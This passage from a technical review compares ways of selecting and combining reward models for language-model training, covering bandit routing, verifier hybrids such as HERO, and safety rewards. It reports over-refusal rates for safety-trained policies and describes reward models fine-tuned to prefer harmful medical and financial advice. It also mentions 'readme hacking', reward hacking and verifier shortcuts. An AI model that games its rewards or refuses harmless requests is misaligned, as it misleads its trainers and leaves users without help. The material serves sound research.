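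The comparison is somewhat unfair to averaging. The researchers used the softmax function to convert the four scores for each question into shares that add up to 1, and a scorer passed only if the good answer's share exceeded 0.5. If the good answer scores one point above each of the others, its share is e / (e + 3), or 48%, so the scorer fails despite ranking it first. Averaging raw scores from models with different scales can narrow the good answer's lead and cause this kind of failure. An ensemble with rescaled scores, tested on ranking alone, might have done much better than 51.51%.

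GPT-5.1 also has to read the question and all four answers to choose a reward model. Anyone paying for that could instead ask it which answer is best, but the experiment doesn't include this option.

### Faults that the documentation doesn't mention

The agent checks a downloaded model by comparing two pieces of text, neither of which shows how the model scores answers. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they trust the documentation, and name "readme hacking" as a risk, where a repository could attract the agent with false claims. Documentation that was accurate when written could also be wrong if somebody has since changed the model's weights.

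Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, showed that a small amount of fine-tuning can change a reward model. They fine-tuned two Skywork-Reward-V2 models, one of which is the default scorer in RLAR, each on 1,000 preference pairs of medical or financial advice with the harmful answer labelled as the better one. In one pair, a parent asks what to do after a two-year-old's first seizure with a fever. The sound answer says a doctor needs to see the child that day, and the harmful one says there is usually no need to rush to the emergency department.

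The researchers tested the models on 799 new pairs in eight areas, from legal advice to home repairs. The original Llama-based model never preferred the harmful answer. After training on medical pairs it did so 88% of the time, and after training on financial pairs more than 95% of the time. The fault spread well beyond the training topic. For example, the medically trained version preferred harmful legal advice in 97% of pairs.

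The change lowered the model's score on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark, only slightly, from 83.8 to 78.5 or 79.0 depending on the training topic. Both scores are still above the 77.9 of the unmodified Qwen-based model. The safety score fell further, from 96.3 to 85.3 or 89.8, but 89.8 would not alarm a developer who didn't know the original score. The faulty models had mostly learned to prefer advice that is harmful but sounds reasonable, and RewardBench 2 contains little such advice.

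Fine-tuning also shrank the average score gap between sound and harmful answers, from 37 points in favour of the sound answer to about 3 points in favour of the harmful one. Smaller gaps would not make the fault less dangerous in GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation scales them up again. A developer who can compare a model with its original could treat smaller gaps as a warning sign, but not as proof of harm. The gaps shrank almost as much when Puri and Prakash trained a model to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers, and that model preferred harmful advice in only 9.5% of pairs.

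Nobody has trained a policy with one of these faulty models, so we don't know how much damage one would do. The experiments cover only two reward models, both from the same company. Even so, it is worth testing any downloaded reward model on answers whose quality is known. A model that prefers harmful advice nine times out of ten would fail a test with 20 pairs of answers, as long as the pairs include that kind of advice. An agent like RLAR's could run such a test automatically, and the test would also catch accidental mistakes, such as assigning maths problems to a model built only to score translations.

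### Learning the choice by trial and error

Earlier methods used no agent and chose from a small, fixed set of reward models. *LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) treated the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts, who must divide plays between trying new machines and returning to the one that has paid best so far.

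In LASeR the machines are reward models. For each batch of prompts, the method computes

selection score = predicted payoff + α × uncertainty

for every reward model and uses the one with the highest result. The prediction depends on the content of the batch, so the method can learn to use one model for maths and another for stories. Suppose model A has a predicted payoff of 0.60 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and model B has 0.50 with 0.30. With α = 1 their selection scores are 0.65 and 0.80, so B gets the batch. If B keeps paying 0.50, its uncertainty shrinks with use and the method returns to A.

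The policy writes 30 answers to each prompt, and the chosen reward model ranks them to form preference pairs for DPO. The score for choosing that reward model is the negative of the training loss on those pairs, so it is high when the policy easily learns to tell the preferred answers from the rejected ones.

Labels can be easy to learn without being correct. A reward model that always scored the longer answer higher would produce very consistent labels, and the bandit might learn to choose it more often. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the policy can already distinguish good answers from bad ones to some extent when this training starts, so labels that fit its tendencies are more likely to be right. By the same logic, the bandit would also choose a reward model more often if it made the same mistakes as the policy.

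LASeR still produced good results. The researchers used it to train Llama-3-8B with four 7-billion-parameter models as scorers. Average accuracy on GSM8K and two tests of general knowledge and reasoning was 76.3% with LASeR, compared with 74.9% for the scorer that ranked highest on a public leaderboard, 74.7% for a random choice of scorer in each batch, and 73.7% for averaging the four scores. Training with LASeR took half as long as training with the averaged scores, because only one scorer had to run at a time. On chat prompts, the model trained with LASeR beat the one trained with the averaged scores in 72.7% of comparisons and the one trained with the leaderboard's top scorer in 56.3%.

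Averaging the raw scores was a weak baseline here too, since the four models may not share a scale. An ensemble that kept only the pairs on which the models agreed most scored 75.4, within a point of LASeR.

### A prior from labelled data

Wu and Lu (2025), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, chose a reward model for each preference pair instead of each batch, and used labeled data to initialize the bandit. They ran four reward models on 50,402 human-labeled pairs and recorded which models got each pair right. They then trained a 135-million-parameter language model to predict, from the prompt and both answers, which reward model to trust.

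These predictions are the starting point for a second bandit, which uses Thompson sampling. For each reward model, the method keeps a bell curve of plausible payoffs on the current pair. It draws one random number from each curve, and the model with the highest draw labels the pair. When there is little evidence about a model, its curve is wide, so it sometimes gets a high draw and is tried again. The payoff is again based on the training loss.

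The table compares policies trained with each method. The first two columns are win rates against the policy before this training, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects.

| Method | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B, a single reward model | 61.9 | 64.8 | 74.2 | 57.0 |
| Random choice for each pair | 58.4 | 61.2 | 73.5 | 56.1 |
| Majority vote of all four | 60.8 | 63.4 | 74.2 | 56.7 |
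| LASeR | 60.5 | 62.4 | 74.0 | 56.4 |
| New bandit without the labelled data | 61.0 | 63.2 | 74.4 | 56.6 |
| Predictions from labelled data only | 61.6 | 64.4 | 74.7 | 56.9 |
| Full method | 63.2 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 57.4 |

The full method beat the single reward model by 0.4 to 1.5 points on these tests. LASeR did worse than the same single reward model on all four, and on a fifth test, MT-Bench. Wu and Lu report that LASeR's type of bandit often settled on one reward model after a few batches and stopped selecting the others. They were testing a competitor's method, with different reward models and a different policy, so their results don't refute the original ones, but they suggest that LASeR's advantage is fragile.

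Wu and Lu also checked how often the chosen reward model was right, by replaying 2,939 labelled pairs from RewardBench 2 as if the policy had just written them. They kept only pairs that at least one of the four models labelled correctly, so perfect selection would score 100%. The bandit without labelled data, which learns from the training loss, scored 85.7%, barely above random choice (84.5%) and below always using the best single reward model (87.7%). This supports the suspicion that how easily a label is learned is a poor guide to whether it is correct.

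The predictions from labelled data reached 87.9% without the bandit and 88.2% with it. On new pairs from one of the training datasets, the predictions scored 90.3%, nine points above the best single model. On the unfamiliar RewardBench 2, the lead was only 0.3 points, or eight pairs. This approach could help developers a lot if their prompts resemble existing labelled data. Other developers may do almost as well by finding the best single reward model.

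Running the method takes little compute. For each pair, it runs the small language model and one reward model, whereas a majority vote runs all four reward models. In a timing test with larger models, the full method was slower than the fastest single reward model but faster than the slowest. Its main additional requirement is labelled data.

### Calling a strong judge for uncertain cases

The choice can also be between a scorer that uses little compute and one that uses much more. Xu and colleagues used a reward model to score most answers and sent only the pairs for which its scores were uncertain to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model used as a judge without further training.

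This requires a measure of when the reward model is unsure. Scores for single answers are a poor basis for one because of their arbitrary zero point, so Xu and colleagues trained a new reward model that reads two answers together and predicts the difference in quality. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and only 6,766 public preference pairs. The uncertainty of a comparison is

u = √(1 + λ × d),

where d grows as the model's internal representation of the pair becomes less like those from its training data, and λ sets the scale. If u is above a threshold such as 1.3, the judge decides. This leaves out pairs on which people simply disagree, where a better judge wouldn't help much.

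The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, which tests whether a scorer can look past style, and the time the whole benchmark took.

| Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent | Time, uncertain pairs | Time, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0 | 68.0 | 518 s | 518 s |
| 10.7% | 71.6 | 70.0 | 1,113 s | 1,093 s |
| 26.7% | 76.6 | 73.5 | 2,200 s | 1,979 s |
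| 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 | 3,007 s | 2,615 s |
| 100% | 88.1 | 88.1 | 5,642 s | 5,642 s |

Sending the judge only the most uncertain 44% of pairs achieved about 70% of the improvement it could offer. The judge took longer on these pairs, presumably because they were harder, so judging time fell by a slightly smaller percentage than the number of calls.

The benefit for a trained policy was much smaller. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 20,000 prompts, with four answers to each. Its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 24.5% to 28.1% with the reward model alone, and to 29.8% when the judge decided 18.3% of the comparisons, which took 21,363 calls. Sending the judge about as many random pairs gave 28.5%. On AlpacaEval, the results after training were 25.4% with the reward model alone, 26.5% with the judge and 26.0% with random pairs. Differences this small could partly be chance,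 and most of the improvement came from the reward model alone.

A developer can reuse an existing judge in this method, but generally not a downloaded reward model, because the uncertainty measure needs a special output layer and access to the training data. The measure also can't detect errors that the reward model learned from its training data. If a reward model had been trained on pairs like those of Puri and Prakash, its uncertainty on medical questions would be low, so the method would not send them to the judge even when the reward model preferred harmful advice.

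## Combining an answer checker with a reward model

Sometimes two existing scorers suit the same prompt. If a maths problem has a reference answer, a verifier can check the solutions, and public reward models for maths can score them too. Both are meant to measure correctness. In October 2025, researchers at Meta released HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization), which runs both on every answer and gives the verifier priority. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) first measures how often each scorer is wrong, then describes the method.

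### Error rates on answers that are hard to check

The team used HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems. Half have answers in awkward formats, and the other half are very difficult. Three language models answered each problem, giving 750 answers. The team tried four score thresholds for accepting an answer with the reward model, AceMath-7B-RM.

| Scorer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
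|---|---|---|
| math_reward, a strict rule-based checker | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| math_verify, as built into the training software | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| math_verify, the separate library | 38.6% | 1.6% |
| general-verifier, a fine-tuned language model | 49.5% | 6.3% |
| AceMath, score of 1 or more | 91.7% | 46.4% |
| AceMath, score of 3 or more | 84.2% | 33.5% |
| AceMath, score of 5 or more | 73.8% | 23.9% |
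| AceMath, score of 7 or more | 62.4% | 18.1% |

The rule-based checkers fail mostly on format. The strictest one rejected a correct "f(x) = 2x" because the policy had put it in a box, and the separate math_verify library rejected a correct pair of lists given in the opposite order. The reward model doesn't depend on the format, but no threshold makes it as reliable as the best checker. With a threshold of 7, it accepts fewer correct answers than that checker and still accepts nearly a fifth of the wrong ones.

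The published accuracies imply that about 387 of the 750 answers were right. The best checker therefore rejected about 122 right answers along with all 363 wrong ones. Every answer it accepted in this sample was right, but about a quarter of its rejections were mistakes.

### Why adding the scores didn't help

The obvious way to use both scorers is to take a weighted sum of their scores. The team tried this by training Qwen3-4B-Base on problems that are easy to verify.

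| Reward | Four easy-to-verify tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Sum, 10% verifier | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| Sum, 50% verifier | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| Sum, 90% verifier | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| Verifier alone | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |

Tao and colleagues describe sums of the verifier and reward model scores as destabilising, but the best of these sums did about as well as the verifier alone. In that case the reward model seems to have added nothing, which is a milder failure than instability.

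The difference in scale between the two rewards may be part of the reason. The verifier's reward differs by only 1 between an accepted and a rejected answer, while AceMath's average score rose from below 5 to above 40 in some training runs. Even with a weight of 90% on the verifier, that difference would be canceled out if AceMath scored the rejected answer 9 points higher. The paper doesn't mention rescaling the scores before adding them, which might have worked better.

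### Rescaling within each verdict

HERO splits the answers to a prompt into those the verifier accepted and those it rejected. Within each part, it converts the reward model's score s into a position between 0 and 1:

p = (s − lowest score in the part) / (highest score in the part − lowest score in the part)

The reward is then

- −α + 2αp for a rejected answer,
- (1 − β) + 2βp for an accepted answer.

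A tiny constant in the denominator of p prevents division by zero. With α = β = 0.1, rejected answers score between −0.1 and 0.1, and accepted answers between 0.9 and 1.1. The reward model can change the order within each group but can't rank a rejected answer above an accepted one.

Suppose three of four answers are right, but the verifier rejects one of them, C, because of its format. The table compares the GRPO advantages from the verifier alone, an equal-weight sum of the raw scores, and HERO.

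| Answer | Verifier | Reward model | Advantage, verifier alone | Advantage, sum | HERO reward | Advantage, HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, right | 1 | 4 | +1.00 | +0.90 | 1.1 | +1.18 |
| B, right | 1 | 2 | +1.00 | −0.30 | 0.9 | +0.78 |
| C, right | 0 | 5 | −1.00 | +0.90 | 0.1 | −0.78 |
| D, wrong | 0 | 1 | −1.00 | −1.51 | −0.1 | −1.18 |

The sum correctly reinforces C but discourages B, although B is also right and the verifier accepted it. HERO reinforces both accepted answers, A and B, but still discourages C, only slightly less than the verifier alone would. If C were a wrong answer that the reward model overrated, the sum would reinforce it as strongly as A, and HERO would do better by discouraging it.

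(A similar split can serve two different goals. *SLIC* (2026), for instance, compares the performance of circuit designs only among valid ones.)

HERO's other component is a weight for each prompt, which multiplies all its rewards:

weight = 0.4 + 2.6 × σ( 6 × (spread − average spread) )

The spread is the standard deviation of the reward model's scores for that prompt, and the average is a running mean over training. A prompt with an average spread gets a weight of 1.7, one with a spread 0.5 above average gets 2.88, and one with a spread 0.5 below average gets 0.52. Tao and colleagues argue that the policy can learn most from prompts whose scores differ widely. But scores might also differ because the reward model is erratic on that kind of problem, and the formula would then give extra weight to noise.

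### Training results

To build its training sets, the team had a model attempt 40,000 problems from OpenMathReasoning, a public dataset. It sampled 2,000 problems whose answers passed the verifier, which it called "easy to verify", and 2,000 whose answers failed, which it called "hard to verify". A mixed set took 1,000 from each group. An answer can also fail because it is wrong, so the hard set probably contains many problems that were hard to solve but not hard to check.

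The policies were Qwen3-4B-Base and OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base, which is weaker at maths. The team briefly trained each model on 2,000 of its own correct solutions, then ran GRPO with almost no KL penalty, using 8 answers per prompt for Qwen and 16 for OctoThinker. The table gives averages over four tests with easily checked answers and two without. For the two without, a GPT model compared each answer with the reference.

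| Training problems | Reward | Qwen, easy tests | Qwen, hard tests | OctoThinker, easy tests | OctoThinker, hard tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before GRPO) | – | 48.2 | 47.1 | 33.3 | 27.0 |
| Easy to verify | Reward model | 56.4 | 54.6 | 38.1 | 28.7 |
| Easy to verify | Verifier | 58.3 | 57.1 | 37.6 | 30.3 |
| Easy to verify | HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 | 40.1 | 32.6 |
| Hard to verify | Reward model | 55.1 | 53.7 | 35.4 | 30.9 |
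| Hard to verify | Verifier | 47.4 | 54.2 | 34.6 | 27.8 |
| Hard to verify | HERO | 56.8 | 56.5 | 41.0 | 34.6 |
| Mixed | Reward model | 55.1 | 54.0 | 35.6 | 30.1 |
| Mixed | Verifier | 56.1 | 58.9 | 35.4 | 28.2 |
| Mixed | HERO | 58.8 | 64.1 | 40.2 | 33.2 |

HERO had the highest average in every comparison. Qwen gained most from HERO when the training problems were easy to verify, averaging 66.3 on the hard tests, compared with 57.1 using the verifier alone. When trained with HERO on hard-to-verify problems, it averaged 56.5, slightly less than with the verifier alone on easy ones. For Qwen, choosing problems that the verifier can check mattered at least as much as adding a reward model. OctoThinker, by contrast, had its best HERO results after training on the hard-to-verify problems.

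The size of these gains is uncertain. HardVerify-Math has only 250 problems, and the policy answered each once, so every score has a margin of error of about 6 points. The choice of test problems can't explain a gap as large as the one between 61.0 and 73.2, but the paper gives no results from repeated training runs. Single measurements can also be noisy. In the paper's training curves, the verifier run and the HERO run started from the same checkpoint, but their accuracies on MATH500 at step 0 were 69.2% and 72.8%.

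The results for the reward model alone are probably better than a developer should expect. In a separate experiment, the team trained a policy against AceMath on hard-to-verify problems. The average reward kept rising, while accuracy on MATH500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to almost zero by step 150. The corresponding MATH500 score in the main results is 79.6, so it must come from an earlier checkpoint or a run that didn't collapse. On easy-to-verify problems, accuracy stayed near 80%.

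A stronger baseline for HERO used an unchanged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the verifier, which compared each answer with the reference and scored it 0 or 1. Qwen3-4B-Base trained with this verifier averaged 62.5 on the hard tests after training on easy problems and 63.3 after training on the mixed set. HERO scored 3.8 points higher in the first case and 0.8 points higher in the second. Replacing a rigid checker with a general language model therefore gives much of HERO's benefit on hard tests without a reward model.

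### Groups in which every verdict is the same

HERO's large gain on easy-to-verify problems can't come mainly from rescuing answers in odd formats, because the team had selected these problems for passing the verifier. Tao and colleagues attribute it to groups in which the verifier gives every answer the same verdict. Such a group produces no update in ordinary GRPO. If the policy solves a problem with probability q, the chance that eight answers all get the same correct verdict is

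q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸.

If a checker scores answers 0 or 1 and each answer is independently correct with probability q, the chance that all eight answers in a group get the same score is less than 1% at q = 0.5, but 43% at q = 0.9 and 66% at q = 0.05. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found that in a rewriting task with a 0-or-1 reward, every answer got zero in 18.34% of groups of eight.

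HERO gives the answers in these groups different rewards, so the policy can still learn from them. The team tested the two ranges separately on easy-to-verify problems.

| Reward model's scores used for | Easy tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 59.4 | 62.2 |
| Accepted answers only | 60.3 | 65.2 |
| Rejected answers only | 61.4 | 68.4 |
| Both parts | 62.0 | 73.2 |

Ranking the rejected answers helped more than ranking the accepted ones. This fits the idea that a solution with one slip is more useful to learn from than one with no sensible plan, though a 0-or-1 reward scores both as 0.

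The reward model's influence in these groups depends on whether HERO's GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, a detail the paper leaves out. Suppose the verifier rejects four answers that the reward model scores 5, 4, 2 and 1. With α = 0.1, HERO's rewards are 0.1, 0.05, −0.05 and −0.1. Dividing by their standard deviation gives advantages of +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26, the same as the raw scores would give. Even with a small α, training on that prompt would then be the same as training against the reward model alone. If every answer in the group is wrong, the update reinforces the wrong answer with the highest score, a problem that Wang's judges also had.

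The division would also cancel HERO's prompt weights, since each weight multiplies a whole group's rewards. Yet the team reports that the weights raised the easy-test average from 60.8 to 62.0 and the HardVerify-Math score from 69.4 to 73.2. Either its version of GRPO doesn't divide, or these gains came from chance differences between runs. Anyone copying the method should first check whether the division is turned on.

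The width of the ranges also mattered. On easy-to-verify training problems, 0.05 gave the best results (62.0 and 73.2), and 0.2 lowered them to 59.4 and 68.6. On the mixed set, 0.1 was best, and narrowing it to 0.05 lowered the easy-test average from 58.8 to 56.4, about the same as the verifier alone. The main results use the best setting for each training set, apparently chosen on the same tests, which would make HERO look a little better than it is. A reward model ten times as large made little difference, raising the first score by 0.8 points and lowering the second by 1.8.

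*VeriGate* (2026) uses a reward model that scores individual steps, but only when the verifier rejects every answer in a group. When the verifier accepts some answers and rejects others, training is ordinary GRPO. The reward model therefore doesn't affect training where the verifier already provides a useful signal, but *VeriGate* also gives up the gain HERO got from ranking accepted answers.

Another remedy is to avoid uninformative groups. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, describes a variant of GRPO called DAPO that filters them out. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) considers selecting prompts in advance with a predicted success rate near one half, which takes one pass of a model over the candidate prompts. It also examines whether more detailed rewards are still worthwhile after counting the compute they use. This is less of a concern for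 HERO, because scoring an answer with AceMath takes little compute. But Tao and colleagues don't compare HERO with a verifier run that selects its prompts this way, and such a run might perform closer to HERO.

### Right answers that the verifier rejects

HERO can't correct the verifier's mistakes when the verifier accepts at least one other answer to the prompt. The highest reward for a rejected answer is α and the lowest for an accepted one is 1 − β, so the two ranges overlap only if α + β is greater than 1. The team tested values of α and β up to 0.2. With both at 0.2, a rejected answer scores at least 0.6 less than any accepted one, however highly the reward model rates it.

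If the verifier rejects the whole group, the reward model can help, because the answer it scores highest then gets a positive advantage. Whole-group rejection may be fairly common with format errors, since a reference answer in an unusual form can cause the verifier to reject every correct solution to that problem. But if some solutions happen to match the expected form, the policy learns to write that form and avoid the others. This does little harm if users want the reference form, though it teaches formatting rather than mathematics.

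Widening the ranges until they overlap would let some rejected answers through, and the error rates on the 750 answers suggest why this is risky. Suppose a developer accepted every answer that the verifier accepted, plus rejected answers with an AceMath score of at least 7. If the two scorers' errors on right answers were independent, this would accept about 76 of the 122 wrongly rejected answers, but also 66 of the 363 wrong ones, so nearly half of the newly accepted answers would be wrong.

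A better verifier seems a more promising remedy. In experiments by Aggarwal and colleagues, unchanged general language models were much better than rule-based programs at recognising equivalent answers. A developer could use such a model as the verifier in HERO, though Tao and colleagues don't report this combination.

The verifier can also accept wrong answers, and *Checking the Checkers* points out that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies this with a task where the policy must replace every digit in a sequence, but the verifier checks only the last one. Correct answers and shortcuts that get only that digit right earn the same reward, and the paper's training method relies on occasional audits to tell them apart. In HERO, the reward model could rank the shortcuts lower, but with β = 0.05 they would still get at least 0.95, far more than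 any rejected answer. The first version of the HERO paper (Tao et al., 2025) acknowledges that an unreliable verifier would put answers in the wrong reward range and weaken the method.

### Using only one scorer on each prompt

A simpler rule is to use the verifier when an answer is checkable and the reward model otherwise. Gulhane and Indurthi (2025) tested this at Zoom in *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, using Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, a small vision-language model. About three quarters of their 21,192 training questions had checkable answers. The table shows the average score on three tests of maths with images, over three training runs.

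| Reward | Maths average |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.3 |
| Reward model on every question | 42.3 |
| Verifier where possible, reward model elsewhere | 44.4 |
| The same, plus a reward for correct format | 45.1 |

The rule beat the reward model alone by about 2 points. Gulhane and Indurthi highlight a larger gap, but they calculate it from the last row, so part of it comes from the format reward. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with a tiny program that measured an answer's similarity to the reference still gave 43.8, so most of the improvement on maths probably came from the verifier. Their main results don't include a run with the verifier alone, which would have tested this directly.

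Under this rule, the reward model's errors can't affect checkable questions, and each answer needs only one scorer. But when the checker gives every answer to a question the same verdict, the policy learns nothing from that question. Neither paper compares the rule with HERO. If a developer applied it to HERO's mixed training set and treated the hard-to-verify half as uncheckable, AceMath would be the only scorer for those problems, which is the same setting in which accuracy collapsed. For problems with reference answers in awkward formats, it is probably safer to keep a verifier as a gate, even an overly strict one. HERO doesn't apply to open-ended questions because they have no reference answer for a gate to check against.

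## Adding a safety reward to a helpfulness reward

A request for malware has no reference answer either, and a reward model trained only on helpfulness hasn't learned when to refuse. A developer can keep that model and add a second reward for safety. If the safety reward is too small, the policy keeps giving dangerous answers, and if it is too large or too crude, the policy starts refusing harmless requests. The best-known methods date from 2023 and 2024, and later work on written rubrics has tested some of their assumptions.

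### Turning written rules into a reward

OpenAI's method came from Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. They had a reward model trained on comparisons of helpfulness, with no unsafe requests in the data, and a written policy that named three kinds of response:

- **Comply:** answer harmless requests, including those that only look dangerous, such as a request to classify a hateful text.
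- **Hard refusal:** apologise briefly and decline, for instance when a user asks for malware.
- **Soft refusal:** respond with empathy but decline, when a user asks for methods of self-harm.

An automatic classifier sorted about 6,700 training prompts into these groups, each with its own rules. The researchers broke the rules down into yes/no statements about the answer, such as "contains a short apology", "judges the user" or "contains disallowed content". A language model, the grader, assessed each statement, and the researchers used the probability it gave to "yes" as a feature. They also combined these probabilities into five broader features, from "ideal" to "disallowed", giving 18 to 23 features for each kind of response.

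A small linear model then turns the features f₁, f₂, … into points and adds them to the existing score:

total reward = reward model's score + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

To fit the weights w, the researchers had a language model write four answers to each prompt: a perfect one, two with deliberate flaws and one that was unacceptable. They knew the right order without asking annotators, because they had chosen the flaws themselves. For every pair of answers, the fitting minimises

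loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse answer − total reward of the better answer).

The loss reaches zero once the better answer scores at least one point higher than the other. Fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop because the reward model stays frozen. About 300 prompts per category were enough.

The total includes the existing score, so the weights have to be large enough to override it. Suppose the reward model gives working malware 5 points and a polite refusal 2. If the rules favour the refusal by 2 points, the malware still scores higher, 5 to 4, and the policy learns to write it. The rules must favour the refusal by at least 4 points to bring the loss to zero. If another reward model's scores are further apart, 4 points might not be enough, so the developer needs to refit the weights whenever they replace the reward model.

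### Unsafe answers and needless refusals

Mu and colleagues used PPO to train a policy of roughly GPT-4's size and compared it with two others, one trained with only the helpfulness data and one trained with human safety data as well. For the safety data, experienced annotators rated four answers to each safety prompt from 1 to 7. The first two columns of the table come from a blind evaluation by members of the research team. WildChat is a collection of real conversations, here filtered for unsafe requests. XSTest contains harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

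| Policy | Unsafe answers, people's verdict | Needless refusals, people's verdict | Unsafe answers, WildChat | Needless refusals, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 6.4% | 1.9% | 30.7% | 0.5% |
| With human safety data | 0.0% | 15.3% | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| With rule-based rewards | 2.7% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 0.5% |

The rules removed most of the unsafe answers and caused few needless refusals. But the first column makes all the policies look safer than they were. Its margins of error imply that it covers every prompt in the evaluation, and only 70 of the 353 called for a hard refusal. If nearly all the unsafe answers were to those 70, the helpfulness-only policy failed on about 30% of them, in line with the WildChat result, and the rule-based policy on about 13%. (That last figure rests on only nine or ten answers.)

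The paper's main measure is an F1 score that weighs the first two columns equally. The rule-based policy scores 97.1, the policy with no safety data 95.8, and the policy with human safety data 91.7. The measure therefore ranks the policy with no safety data, which often helps with dangerous requests, above the policy with human safety data, which never did so in the test. A developer who considers a dangerous answer worse than a needless refusal could reasonably prefer the human data.

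A fixable data problem may also have held back the human-data policy. Its first version refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation, because only a third of the harmless training prompts came with an example of a bad refusal. The researchers added refusals by hand and retrained it, but it still refused 15% of the harmless prompts, possibly in part because of remaining gaps in the data. Safety labels made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, so even a small amount of safety data can make a reward model overcautious.

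The WildChat figures come from the same kind of grader that supplied the training reward. The difference was smaller with Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier, which classified 14.3% of the helpfulness-only policy's answers as unsafe, compared with 4.8% of the rule-based policy's.

### What the size of the weights changes

In experiments with a smaller policy, the researchers also set weights by hand. An ideal answer earned 1 point, disallowed content lost 1, and the other weights fell in between. In a second run, they multiplied all the weights by ten.

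| Reward | Unsafe answers | Needless refusals | Hard refusals in the right style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness reward model alone | 15.1% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| Plus hand-set weights | 3.8% | 9.7% | 2.9% |
| Plus hand-set weights × 10 | 1.4% | 12.3% | 67.5% |
| Plus fitted weights | 5.5% | 6.3% | 76.7% |
| Reward model with human safety data | 0.7% | 24.7% | 93.8% |
| The same, plus fitted weights | 3.8% | 8.3% | 83.5% |

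(The appendix that reports these results seems to have the headings for unsafe answers and needless refusals the wrong way round, so the table follows the paper's main text.)

With the small hand-set weights, the policy usually refused when it should, but almost never in the required style. An ideal refusal earned only two thirds of a point more than a clumsy one, and differences in the reward model's own scores could easily outweigh that. Multiplying the weights by ten corrected much of the style and prevented more unsafe answers, but also caused more needless refusals. Fitting the weights gave the best balance, though not the safest policy.

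The last two rows are the most useful for reuse. Adding the rules to an overcautious reward model cut needless refusals by two thirds without any new preference labels, though unsafe answers rose by 3 points. A developer who downloads a reward model that is too cautious or too permissive could try adding the rules too.

The method needs a strong grader. On 518 answers that the researchers had labelled by hand, the largest grader judged about 94% of the yes/no statements correctly and the next largest about 75%. Policies trained with weaker graders refused more harmless requests. The method also needs a label for each prompt saying which kind of response it calls for, and annotators agreed with only 85% of the automatic "comply" labels. According to The Decoder's *Rule-Based Rewards*, OpenAI says it has used the method since GPT-4.

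### A sum that works like a logical AND

A developer may have two finished reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and no written policy or prompt labels. To stop a high score on one from making up for a low score on the other, Wang and colleagues, in *Transforming and Combining Rewards*, transform each score before adding:

transformed score = log σ(score − reference score).

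The reference is the score of an answer that is just good enough. In the Bradley-Terry model, σ(score − reference) is the probability that an annotator would prefer the new answer to that one, so the transformed score is the logarithm of the probability that the new answer is good. Adding the transformed scores for helpfulness and harmlessness multiplies these probabilities. If the two judgements are independent for a given answer, the product is the probability that the answer is both helpful and harmless, as in a logical AND.

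Take two answers with the same raw total and set both references to 0.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Raw sum | Chance of being good in each | Chance of both | Transformed sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 6 | −4 | 2 | 99.8% and 1.8% | 1.8% | −4.02 |
| Balanced | 1 | 1 | 2 | 73% and 73% | 53% | −0.63 |

The raw sum gives the balanced and unbalanced answers the same score. With the transformed sum and a KL coefficient of 1, ideal training multiplies the ratio of the balanced answer's probability to the unbalanced answer's by about 30.

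The transformation also reduces the reward for improving an answer that is already good. If one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%, training on raw scores multiplies the second answer's relative probability by about 10, while training on transformed scores with the same KL coefficient multiplies it by only 1.01. A reader would hardly notice the difference between the two answers, and the reward model probably can't measure it reliably. With the transformation, the policy gains little from pushing a score to extremes, where reward hacking is most likely.

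To test this, Wang and colleagues trained two small reward models on public preference data for helpfulness and harmlessness, then used them to train a small PaLM 2 policy with PPO. An answer counted as a win if a larger reward model scored it above the starting policy's median on both properties. The transformed sum won more often than the best weighted sum of raw scores at every distance from the starting policy. It also won more often in best-of-n, where the policy doesn't change, so the gain doesn't come only from less reward hacking. Under heavy optimisation, the raw sum's results got worse, while the transformed sum's held up much better.

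In runs that used only one reward, the policies trained on transformed scores also relied less on two shortcuts: turning answers into lists, and telling users to consult a therapist or lawyer.

These experiments provide less evidence about refusals than the word "harmlessness" suggests. The researchers trained the policy on the combined reward using only prompts from the helpfulness dataset, which gave it few dangerous requests to train on. The larger reward model used to determine wins was also trained on the same preference data as the two small ones, so it could share their errors.

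### The reference score is a hidden weight

The transformed sum has no weights, but the choice of reference has the same effect. If the developer lowers the harmlessness reference in the example from 0 to −6, the unbalanced answer's harmlessness of −4 is above the reference. Its transformed sum becomes −0.13, compared with −0.31 for the balanced answer, so the unbalanced answer now ranks higher. A low reference makes a property easy to satisfy, so training concentrates on the other property.

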